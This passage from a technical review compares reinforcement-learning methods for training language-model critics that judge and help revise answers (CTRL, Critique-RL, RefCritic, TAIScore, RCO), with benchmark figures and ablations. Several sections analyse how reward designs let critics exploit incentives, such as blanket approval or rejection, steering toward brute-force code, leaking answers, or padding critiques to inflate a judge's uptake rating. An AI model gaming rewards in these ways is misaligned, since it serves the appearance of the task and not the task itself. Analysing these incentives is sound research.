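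The headline figures on Xie and colleagues' project page are relative gains of 106.1% and 23.5% over the generator's first answers on CodeContests after five rounds. The first is Qwen2.5-Coder's rise from 7.88% to 16.24%, or 8.4 percentage points, and the second is GPT-4o's rise from 20.61% to 25.45%, or 4.8 points. Relative gains are much larger on CodeContests than on the other two benchmarks because it has the lowest starting scores and the largest improvements. Averaged over all three benchmarks, five rounds raised Qwen2.5-Coder from 38.75% to 42.77% and GPT-4o from 43.53% to 45.83%, relative gains of 10% and 5%. Comparing the trained critic with the untrained one over the same five rounds is a fairer measure of what training added. On CodeContests, the trained critic's advantage is 7.0 points with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator and 5.9 with GPT-4o.

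### Slower programs

The advice from CTRL's critic made programs slower. On LiveCodeBench, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, 10.54% of first programs exceeded the time limit. After one round of revision, 16.61% did with CTRL as the critic, compared with 8.93% with GPT-4o. Timeouts count as failures, and with CTRL their share of all failures rose from about 15% to about 25%.

Xie and colleagues say that the revised programs take longer to run because they are more comprehensive. One of their sample critiques suggests another explanation, that the critic may steer the generator toward slower algorithms. The task is to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The first program makes fast sweeps through the string but counts some substrings twice. The critic recommends nested loops that check every possible substring and doesn't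 point out the double counting. That method is simple and easy to get right, but its running time grows much faster with the length of the string.

A pass-or-fail reward would encourage such advice wherever the tests have loose time limits, because a slow program that passes gets the same reward as a fast one, and brute force is often the safest way to a right answer. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

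### Grading answers by counting verdicts

A reward model scores answers so that a system can choose the best one or train a generator on the scores. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score. CTRL's critic also writes assessments, but it judges each answer only "correct" or "incorrect", so two competing answers will often get the same verdict.

Xie and colleagues get a finer score by sampling many critiques of each answer and counting how many end in "correct". If 11 of 16 critiques of the first answer end that way and 6 of 16 do for the second, the first answer ranks higher. They tested this on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, math and code. They used 350 pairs of answers generated by GPT-4o.

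The critic picked the better answer in 64.3% of the 350 pairs, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Guessing would give 50%. Its score was close to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, and the critic did particularly well on code. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques per answer. *DeepCritic* (2025) also found that, for math solutions, taking the majority verdict of eight critiques improved every critic in the comparison.

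Counting verdicts uses only the last line of each critique. In *RTLC* (2026), a model instead writes ten assessments of a JudgeBench pair, reads all ten and then decides. Its decision differed from the majority verdict on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. Improving on the majority this way seems to require a capable model. Mirzaei asked small models to pick the best of eight of their own math answers, and compared that pick with the most common of the eight. The most common answer did better by 5 to 17 points for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest model picked the first answer about three quarters of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the difference between the two methods was too small to tell from zero.

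Judges trained by reinforcement learning have since scored well above CTRL. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of judges on 620 JudgeBench pairs. Five earlier judges whose training included reinforcement learning scored between 55.8% and 63.7%. Their own 14-billion-parameter judge scored 74.5%, and 77.9% after further training on a few hundred examples from related datasets. It learned from discussions among several stronger models, and Qian and colleagues kept only the discussions that ended in agreement with a human preference, so it depends on human labels in a way that CTRL doesn't.

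*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge with 26 billion parameters, trained with GRPO mostly on preference labels from another model. It scored 88.3%, against 87.4% for a judge about nine times its size. The smaller judge's score fell to 83.7% when it was limited to 4,096 tokens, because some assessments never reached a verdict. CTRL's critiques had a limit of 1,024 tokens.

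These scores aren't directly comparable with CTRL's. The 26-billion-parameter judge was tested on a smaller set of pairs, and both new judges start from later models and read the two answers side by side. Even so, CTRL's 64.3% is no longer a strong result. Neither new judge learned from revisions, so their scores don't show that the revision reward is a bad way to train a judge.

### Revision compared with fresh attempts at equal cost

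Xie and colleagues don't report results for revision without a critique or for independent attempts using the same amount of compute, and a critic has to outperform both baselines. The untrained critic has to substitute for the first baseline. If its critiques are worse than no critique, this comparison overstates the benefit of the trained critic.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt telling a model to find and fix problems in its previous answer with one that said only "Please re-answer." The short prompt did better on competition math and about equally well on code. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) found instead that adding an explicit critique before each revision helped slightly, raising accuracy on 500 competition problems from 80.4% to 81.6%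 for one model and from 55.6% to 58.0% for another. Effects of this size are too small to explain CTRL's seven-point lead over the untrained critic on CodeContests, but large enough to account for its one-point leads on the easier benchmarks.

Xie and colleagues don't compare five rounds of revision with the second baseline, several independently generated programs, and this is a bigger gap in the evidence. They compare the result with a single program and with other critics, but five rounds can involve eleven generated texts: a first program, five critiques and five revisions.

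A rough calculation suggests that choosing among fresh programs could have worked about as well as repeated revision. With ten texts, the generator could write five separate programs, the critic could judge each one once, and the system could submit one that the critic approved. Suppose each program has a 7.88% chance of being correct, and the critic approves 63% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. The system would then solve about 20% of problems, compared with 22% for five rounds of revision under the two-state chain. Both figures are too high, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Still, CTRL's critic may be about as useful for choosing among fresh programs as for giving advice.

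Xi and colleagues did compare a trained critic with independent sampling, using the same number of generated texts for each. On competition math, they found that a majority vote over K sets of answer, critique and revision was a better use of compute than a majority vote over 3K independent answers. Two features of the test favor revision. Counting generated texts leaves out the compute needed to reread the earlier answer and critique. They had also fine-tuned the generator on 12,000 example revisions, so it was already trained to use feedback.

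Without a trained critic, revision has mostly failed to beat independent attempts. *Refining Over Resampling* reports clear wins over majority voting, such as 47.2% against 39.5% on olympiad problems, but both methods start from eight answers and revision adds twelve model calls for each, so it uses 104 calls against eight. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team two months later, compared the methods with equal computation. In it, a model revises each answer until a revision reproduces it word for word, then spends the rest of its budget on new answers. This tied with majority voting on three of five math benchmarks and lost on the other two by up to 7.3 points. It was faster, because a computer can check repeated text in parallel. On one set of problems it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, against 176.5 for voting, with the same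 accuracy.

For the same experiments, Bilal and colleagues define net repair as repairs minus regressions, as a share of all revisions. It was a good predictor of whether revision or voting would win across their combinations of model and benchmark, with a correlation of 0.76. Their method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when net repair was above 0.25%, but lost by 8.7 points when it was negative. CTRL's first round on CodeContests has a net repair of 3.9%, far above that threshold, while the figure for GPT-4o on MBPP+ is 0.16%, which is below it. The threshold comes from comparisons with voting on math problems, so it may not apply to code, where a system needs some other way to choose among programs.

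Gu and colleagues investigated why revision lags behind. With Gemini 2.5 and several open reasoning models, independent attempts beat an equal number of successive revisions on both math and code. For code, they chose among the attempts by running them on the public example tests and on additional tests that a model wrote. Picking the best answer from the chain of revisions in the same way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The main problem was that the models explored too little. With an earlier solution in view, they thought for less time and wrote something similar, sometimes repeating the same program even after seeing it fail a test. Longer prompts weren't the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower accuracy.

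However, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that step-by-step refinement, with a vote weighted by the model's certainty in each answer, beat independent attempts at matched compute on several families of open models.

If lack of exploration is the main obstacle, a trained critic might help, since CTRL's critiques led to larger rewrites than those from the untrained model. When a critic tells the generator to start again with a different algorithm, it provides some of the variety of a fresh attempt and a reason to avoid the approach that failed.

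## Critique-RL: separate rewards for judging an answer and for helping to fix it

CTRL rewards the critic's verdict only indirectly, through the revision that follows. Xi and colleagues found that critics trained this way tend to either leave wrong answers uncorrected or make right ones wrong. Critique-RL, their method from October 2025, rewards the critic for both its verdict and the revision.

### Three rewards based on revisions

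The finding comes from an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The generator and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s*₂ be the same for the revision. Xi and colleagues tried three rewards:

- the revision reward, *s*₂
- the difference reward, *s*₂ − *s*₁
- the correction reward, which is 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong

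| First answer → revision | Revision reward | Difference reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The revision and difference rewards produced what the paper calls conservative critics. Regressions fell, but repairs hardly rose, because the critic encouraged the generator to keep its answers. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, which increased repairs but did not reduce regressions. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

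It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects. The critic can't change the first answer, so subtracting *s*₁ lowers the reward for every critique of that answer by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

A worked example shows where the lopsidedness comes from. Take a generator that is right 45.74% of the time. A critic that always says "correct", so that nothing changes, earns an average revision reward of 0.457. Now suppose that another critic objects to everything, and that the generator responds by repairing a fifth of its wrong answers and breaking a quarter of its right ones. This critic earns

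0.5426 × 0.20 + 0.4574 × 0.75 = 0.452,

so the revision reward favors silence. The correction reward favors objecting. It pays the silent critic 0.2 × 0.4574, or 0.091, and the objecting critic 0.177, although the objecting critic leaves the generator slightly worse off. A critic could break almost five right answers for every wrong one it repaired and still come out ahead.

Most critics have some evidence about whether an answer is wrong, and the reward determines how likely an error must be before they should object. With the same repair and breakage rates, a critic under the revision reward should object only if the answer has a better than 56% chance of being wrong. Under the correction reward, the threshold is 20%. The 3B generator got about a third of the GSM8K test questions wrong, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best to approve everything under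 the revision reward and reject everything under the correction reward. The critics in the experiment drifted in those directions.

Better judgment would raise all three rewards, but the signal is noisy, as it was for CTRL. In the example, a critic that correctly rejects a wrong answer still gets no reward four times out of five. Xi and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that rewards based on the generator's answers are designed to improve helpfulness and don't account for discrimination.

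### Verdicts first, then revisions

Critique-RL begins with supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 critiques. To avoid relying on a stronger model, Xi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write critiques and filtered them by whether the resulting revision was correct. Two 500-step stages of reinforcement learning follow.

In stage one, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The generator doesn't revise its answers, which saves compute. The prompt asks the critic to judge every step of the solution, but the reward depends only on its verdict on the final answer. A penalty keeps the critic close to its fine-tuned starting point.

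Stage two brings back the revision reward and keeps part of the verdict reward. If *v* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, the critic maximizes

*s*₂ + β₁ × *v* − β₂ × drift,

where drift measures how far the critic's probabilities have moved from those of the stage-one critic (the measure is called KL divergence). The weights β₁ and β₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

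With β₁ at 0.2 and the rates from the example, the critic should object when an answer has more than a 53% chance of being wrong. A larger β₁ moves this threshold closer to 50%. The verdict reward also gives the critic a clear signal on every answer, whatever the generator does with the advice. The paper sets β₁ to 0.2 in its main text but 0.9 in an appendix, which tests only values from 0.88 to 0.92, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the balance between the two rewards.

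### Results on math problems

In the main experiments, the generator and the critic were both Qwen2.5 models with either 3 or 7 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 example revisions, so that it would follow critiques, and then froze it. They trained the critic on problems from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions). The table gives the 7B results on test questions from the same datasets. "Accuracy" is the share of answers that were correct after one revision, and "verdicts" is the share of first answers that the critic judged correctly.

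| Critic | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K verdicts | AQuA accuracy | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 45.74 | – | 75.66 | – | 63.39 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.84 | 67.59 | 78.77 | 79.42 | 59.45 | 68.67 |
| CTRL baseline | 53.86 | 71.42 | 81.35 | 83.44 | 64.96 | 71.66 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 85.20 | 87.72 | 90.43 | 65.75 | 78.09 |

Xi and colleagues built their own version of CTRL as a baseline. It uses GRPO with a reward based on revisions, but replaces CTRL's first stage with fine-tuning on the 6,000 math critiques. This makes it a fair test of CTRL's reward, but not of Xie and colleagues' original critic.

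Critique-RL improved MATH accuracy by 12.7 points over the first answers. The fine-tuned critic already achieved about half of that gain, and reinforcement learning added 6.6 points. Like the CTRL results, the comparison does not include revision without a critique.

The AQuA result is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with 254 test questions, which would mean Critique-RL got six more questions right than the first answers did and two more than the CTRL baseline. The fine-tuned critic did worse than no critic. Verdict accuracy also looks less impressive given that a critic could score 63% on AQuA and 76% on GSM8K by approving every answer, and 54% on MATH by rejecting every answer.

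The critics also helped on two sets of questions from outside the training data. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 85.1% for the CTRL baseline. On TheoremQA, which has questions that require applying theorems from math and science, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4%, compared with 21.1% for CTRL.

### What each part of the training adds

Xi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method in the 3B version. For comparison, accuracy on MATH was 44.2% with the fine-tuned critic, which judged 66.5% of answers correctly, and 46.1% with the CTRL baseline, which judged 69.3% correctly.

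| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | AQuA accuracy | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage two only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Stage two without the verdict reward and drift penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage two with the difference reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Stage two with the correction reward | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

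Better verdicts alone did little to improve revisions, so the critic needed both rewards. Stage one raised verdict accuracy on MATH by 12 points, but accuracy after revision rose by less than 2 points and only matched the CTRL baseline, whose verdicts were far less accurate.

The order of the stages mattered less. Stage two alone, which uses both rewards from the start, scored only one point below the full method on MATH. It also beat the CTRL baseline, so Critique-RL's advantage doesn't come only from its longer training. More training does help, though, as a second round of both stages raised MATH accuracy from 48.6% to 51.0%.

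Without the verdict reward and the drift penalty, stage two reversed some of the gains from stage one. Verdict accuracy on AQuA fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, about the level of the CTRL baseline.

The difference reward ranks critiques of a given answer exactly as the revision reward does, so comparing their results gives a rough check on chance variation. Using the difference reward in stage two lowered AQuA accuracy by 2.8 points, or seven questions, so differences of a few points on AQuA are weak evidence for any particular design.

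### When an oracle supplies the verdict

To measure helpfulness separately, Xi and colleagues also used the answer key to identify wrong answers, so the critic only had to give useful feedback. With the 7B models on MATH, accuracy after revision was 55.7% with the fine-tuned critic, 57.6% with the CTRL baseline and 63.1% with Critique-RL. Assuming right answers were left unchanged, the generator repaired 18%, 22% and 32% of its wrong answers, respectively. Critique-RL's critic therefore gives more useful feedback, in addition to judging answers more accurately. Xi and colleagues conclude that the two skills are not entirely independent, which is plausible because a critic that has located an error can more easily explain it.

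On AQuA, the oracle raised Critique-RL's accuracy from 65.7% to 78.3%. The critic's advice was good enough to fix many of the wrong answers, but its mistaken verdicts lost most of the benefit. Those verdicts explain the weak result better than unhelpful advice does.

The better advice could also come from leakage, which neither reward discourages. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs. It rated 93.3% as high-quality, but they don't report how many gave away the answer. Another of their experiments suggests that leakage isn't the only cause. They used reinforcement learning to train the 7B generator to solve MATH problems directly, and it reached only 49.78%. A critic that just replaced the generator's answers with its own would probably have scored closer to that figure than to 58.40%.

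Training the generator to correct itself, with the method of Kumar and colleagues and the same training data, came closer to Critique-RL. The generator scored 56.52% on MATH, less than two points lower, but its verdicts were much less accurate, at 72.5%. Critique-RL's better verdicts are therefore a stronger argument for a separate critic than its modest gain in MATH accuracy.

### A similar reward for longer critiques

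*RefCritic* used a two-part reward in July 2025, three months before Critique-RL, in response to a disappointing result with supervised fine-tuning. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American math competition, fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Even the 80.6% may mean little, because the generator was right only 14.4% of the time. Unless the test set contained an unusual share of right answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%.

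In *RefCritic*, the generator revises an answer only if the critic rejects it. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer, it also earns the fraction of eight revisions that are correct. Approving a wrong answer earns nothing, so the critic has no incentive to let errors pass. With the repair rate from the earlier example, the critic maximizes its expected reward by rejecting an answer once it has a 45% chance of being wrong, a slightly lower threshold than under Critique-RL.

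Eight revisions per critique give a less noisy reward than one, but generating them takes a lot of compute. The training therefore used only the verdict reward for the first 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300. The team trained one critic from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and another from a 14B reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. Each critic's generator was the model it was trained from. The figures are percentages of correct answers after one revision.

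| Critic | Qwen, AIME 2025 | Qwen, OlympiadBench | Reasoning model, AIME 2025 | Reasoning model, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 14.4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned only | 15.0 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 80.4 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 80.3 |

For the reasoning model, nearly all of the improvement came before the revision reward was introduced. For Qwen, the last 300 steps helped more, but part of that gain came from training longer. When the extra steps used only the verdict reward, accuracy on AIME 2025 reached 19.6%, so the revision reward added 1.6 points there. It added 1.3 and 2.1 points on the other two benchmarks. These gains are smaller than Critique-RL's ablations suggest, perhaps because a critic that reasons at length already identifies the errors while reaching its verdict.

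Unlike Critique-RL, *RefCritic* also had help from a 32B reasoning model, which wrote the roughly 10,000 critiques used for fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, so some of the benefit may come from the critic working on the problem for longer. The generator sees only the critic's suggestions, and the critic is prompted not to reveal the answer. A filter removed leaked answers from the fine-tuning data, but the reward doesn't penalize them.

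The critic for the reasoning model was more useful for discarding wrong answers than for guiding revisions. A majority vote over eight of the generator's answers scored 61.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.3% for one answer with critique and revision. A vote over 64 answers scored 62.0%, and 68.1% when the critic first removed the answers it judged wrong.

A verdict reward can also reinforce a correct rejection that rests on an invented error. *RefCritic* partly checks for this with a benchmark that tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution, which a critic that mostly invented errors would struggle to do. The critic based on the reasoning model scored 77.1 on average, up from 68.8 before training, although it was trained without labels for individual steps.

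### Tests outside math

Critique-RL did less well in a later test by Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, they adapted it to generating working web pages with Qwen3.5-9B. The first versions of the pages scored 30.2 and 23.5 on their two benchmarks. Revision with critiques from the untrained model raised the scores to 32.8 and 31.1. With a critic trained by Critique-RL and a fixed generator, the revised pages scored 33.8 and 28.5, so training the critic helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Critique-RL was a baseline for a rival method in this test, and Meng and colleagues may not have tuned it much.

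Their own method trains a single model to generate, criticize and revise, and they used it to compare four rewards for the critic's role:

| Reward for critiques | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement after revision only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

This supports the two-stage order more strongly than the original ablations do. But the generator was learning at the same time, so the scores also reflect how each reward affected the model's ability to write pages.

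The same problem arises when training the model that receives the criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer science questions and then respond to a challenge that might or might not be justified. Rewarding only the final answer raised repairs from 2.8% to 3.9% of questions, but regressions rose from 2.7% to 3.7%, which cancelled the benefit. A reward that scored repairs, regressions and unchanged answers separately raised repairs to 7.5% and held regressions at 3.3%. *ProCrit* (2026) applies the two-part critic reward outside math, to detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text. It rewards feedback only if it leads a frozen generator to a verifiable improvement.

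### The extra answer key

The verdict reward requires checking the first answer as well as the revision. In math this adds almost no work, because the same answer key checks both. The requirement is harder to meet on tasks without a key, because a verdict reward needs a standard for how good a single draft is, while a revision reward can rely on a judge that picks the better of two drafts.

Xi and colleagues also tested the method on news summaries, using a reward model instead of an answer key. The reward model rated each summary from 1 to 10, and the critic received a higher reward the closer its own rating was to the reward model's. Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98. On the reward model's original scale, the average summary scored 19.69 before revision, 19.94 after revision with the untrained critic and 20.81 after revision with the trained one. Because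 the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, it is unclear whether the critic learned to recognize good summaries or just what this reward model scores highly.

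## TAIScore: critics for writing and research tasks that have no answer key

Unit tests can't check creative writing, so a critic for it has to get its reward from a judge model, as Xi and colleagues' critic did for news summaries. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), a reward for such tasks. Its judge reads the critique with the original and revised drafts and assesses whether the critique deserves credit for the improvement.

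### Giving credit to a critique

A reward that compares only the drafts before and after revision can misjudge a critique. Suppose a critic writes that a story's ending is abrupt, and the generator leaves the ending alone but fixes some clumsy dialogue. The story improves, so the critic is rewarded for advice that had no effect. Another critic correctly points out that the villain has no motive, but the generator fails to rework the plot and makes the story worse, so the critic gets no reward for good advice. Scoring only the text of the critique avoids both mistakes, but it rewards advice that reads well even if the generator can't carry it out.

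GRPO already reduces the first problem, because no critique gains an advantage if the story would have improved whatever the critic wrote. Some useless critiques still look better than useful ones by chance, as with unit tests, and a judge model also makes mistakes about which draft is better.

### Larger critics and larger generators

Before training anything, Kim and colleagues tested how much each model's size matters. They used 1,000 tasks from *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of requests for creative, persuasive, informative and technical writing. A model writes five criteria for each task, and a model scores the answer on each criterion.

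In one set of comparisons, a larger critic replaced a smaller one while the first answer and the generator stayed the same. In the other, a larger generator replaced a smaller one and revised the same first answer using the same critique. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rated the quality of each critique and how closely the revision followed it. The table shows how the ratings changed from the smaller model to the larger one, on a ten-point scale.

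| Model replaced | Quality of critique | How closely revision followed it | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B → 32B (three Qwen generators) | +0.10 to +0.17 | −0.22 to +0.01 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Critic, 8B → 70B (two Llama generators) | +0.32 to +0.33 | +0.01 to +0.04 | +0.13 to +0.15 |
| Generator, 3B–8B → 32B or 70B (four cases) | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

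The larger critics wrote critiques that the judge preferred, but these improved the revisions only slightly. Changing the generator had a larger effect, but a 70B model would probably improve a 3B model's draft without any critique, and the comparison doesn't include that condition. The ratings of how closely the revisions followed the advice are better evidence that larger generators make more use of critiques.

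A critic can give advice that is too difficult for the generator to carry out. In one task, Qwen3-8B had written a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was meant to shape the characters and themes. An 8B critic recommended adding a former rival, strengthening the link between calligraphy and freedom, and showing the journey's effect on society in the ending. The generator made most of these changes. A 32B critic recommended coordinating the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The generator added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but did not connect the rival to the climax. The judge rated the 32B critique higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but rated its revision lower for how well it followed the critique (3.50 against 8.75).

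Kim and colleagues picked this case because it shows the mismatch, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better. Their averages support the warning, since Qwen3-8B's revisions improved slightly more with the 32B critic than with the 8B critic, even though it followed the 32B critic's advice less closely. An ambitious critique that the generator only partly follows can help more than a modest one it follows fully.

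### How the judge scores a critique

To compute TAIScore, gpt-oss-120b reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It then rates four things from 1 to 10:

- validity: whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable
- uptake: whether the revision follows the critique
- targeted improvement: whether the revision is better on the issue that the critique raised
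- faithfulness: whether the critique and the revision stick to the original task

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. This score is not calculated from the four ratings by a formula. The judge writes the ratings first, so it has assessed each aspect before it gives the final score. Under its instructions, the judge should give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique, and should not reward unnecessary length.

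Training then works as it did for CTRL, with a fixed generator and one revision per critique, but each group has four critiques instead of eight.

Kim and colleagues compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards from the same judge. The outcome reward is based only on the two answers. It is 1 if the revision is better than the first answer, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The critique-quality reward is the average of six ratings of the critique's text, without regard to the revision.

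TAIScore's finer scale may explain part of its advantage over the outcome reward. If revisions beat the first answer 80% of the time whatever the critic writes, all four critiques in a group earn the same reward of 1 in about 41% of groups, and the critic learns nothing from those groups. A ten-point score produces fewer ties. The experiments don't include an outcome reward on the same ten-point scale, which would show how much the judge's view of the critique adds.

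### Results with a fixed generator

The critic and the generator both started as Qwen3-8B. After training the critics on 6,000 writing tasks, Kim and colleagues had the unchanged generator revise the same first answers using different kinds of feedback. WritingBench scores are on a 100-point scale here.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain over first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
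| The same general advice for every answer | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic, critique-quality reward | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic, outcome reward | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The untrained critic, gpt-oss-120b, also served as the judge. Its critiques raised scores by only half a point over no critique, while the trained 8B critic's raised them by 1.8 points. Critiques written for other answers led to lower scores than no feedback, so the trained critic's advice helps because it is specific to the draft.

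The comparison doesn't include an untrained 8B critic, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.8 points came from training and how much Qwen3-8B could already have provided. The closest substitutes are the critics trained with the two simpler rewards, which started from the same model. TAIScore beat them by 0.7 and 0.9 points. The critic's prompt tells it not to rewrite the response, but Kim and colleagues don't report how much of the revised text was copied from the critiques. A critic could raise its uptake rating by writing sentences for the generator to copy.

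### Training the critic and the generator in turn

A critic trained on one generator's mistakes may become less useful once the generator stops making them. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the two models. In each of three rounds, they first trained the critic with TAIScore, with the generator fixed. The generator then revised its own answers using the new critic's advice, and gpt-oss-120b compared each revision with the original answer without seeing the critique. They then trained the generator on the pairs in which gpt-oss-120b preferred the revision.

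The generator learned from these pairs by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. This teaches the generator to write first answers that resemble its revisions. The scores below are for answers it wrote without a critic. The figures for HelloBench, another writing benchmark, are for its creative-writing tasks. The last column is the share of reference key points that the generator's research reports covered.

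| Critic used to produce the training pairs | WritingBench | HelloBench | Research key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| 8B critic, critique-quality reward | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| 8B critic, outcome reward | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore, trained in turn with the generator | 76.72 | 54.62 | 76.14 |

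The total gain on WritingBench was 4.4 points, of which 3.1 were achieved with the untrained 120B critic. Training a static critic with TAIScore added 0.55, and alternating added a further 0.76. Critiques may have contributed little even to the first 3.1 points, because the judge discarded every revision it didn't prefer. Training on the best revisions written without feedback might have achieved much of the same gain, but none of the conditions tested this.

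The benefit of alternating also has two possible explanations, the critic's adaptation and the generator's fresher training pairs. With the static critic, the generator trained once on 6,000 pairs, all based on answers from its original version. With alternation, it trained in three rounds of 2,000 pairs and produced new answers and revisions before each round. Isolating the effect of the critic's adaptation would require running the same three rounds with a frozen critic.

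On WritingBench and the research tasks, the differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated sets of answers. But these sets all came from the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. On HelloBench, the 0.8-point advantage of alternating is within the variation between sets.

### Using a critic trained for another generator

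Kim and colleagues also tested whether a critic trained for one generator helps another. They trained three critics from the same starting model, one each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and used each critic's advice to produce DPO pairs for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 on WritingBench after training on the pairs from its own critic. It scored 74.62 with the Llama-3.2-3B critic and 75.08 with the Qwen3-4B critic, gaining 63% and 76% as much as it did with its own.

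Most of the benefit seems to transfer, but this is less impressive given the earlier result that the untrained 120B critic led to a score of 75.41, higher than with either mismatched critic. There was again no untrained 8B critic, so we can't tell whether training a critic for a different generator was better than not training it at all. Both mismatched critics were trained with smaller generators than the one they later critiqued, which is similar to the situation of a critic whose generator has improved since the critic was trained.

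### RCO: counting preferences over revisions

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which used an outcome reward but averaged out more of the noise. For each critique, the generator writes five revisions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares each one with the original answer twice, swapping the order to cancel any bias toward either position. The critique's utility *U* is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half.

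Unlike GRPO, RCO collects all its critiques before training begins. If the original critic writes critique *c* with probability *p*(*c*), the training target is

*p*\*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × exp(*U*(*c*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β controls how far the critic may move from its original behavior. For example, take two equally likely critiques with utilities of 0.9 and 0.5. With β at 0.2, the better one becomes *e*² times as likely as the other, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%.

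Yu and colleagues trained critics for dialogue, summarization, question answering, math and code. They compared RCO with a method that trains the critic on a judge's preferences between critiques, without using the revisions. These are the results for a critic based on Llama-3-8B, averaged over several Llama generators. GPT-4 judged the preferences in the first column, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

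| Critic | Preference for revision over first answer | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | – | 17.1 | 42.1 | 35.8 |
| None (revision without critique) | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RCO | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 82.2 | 36.9 | 76.1 | 41.6 |

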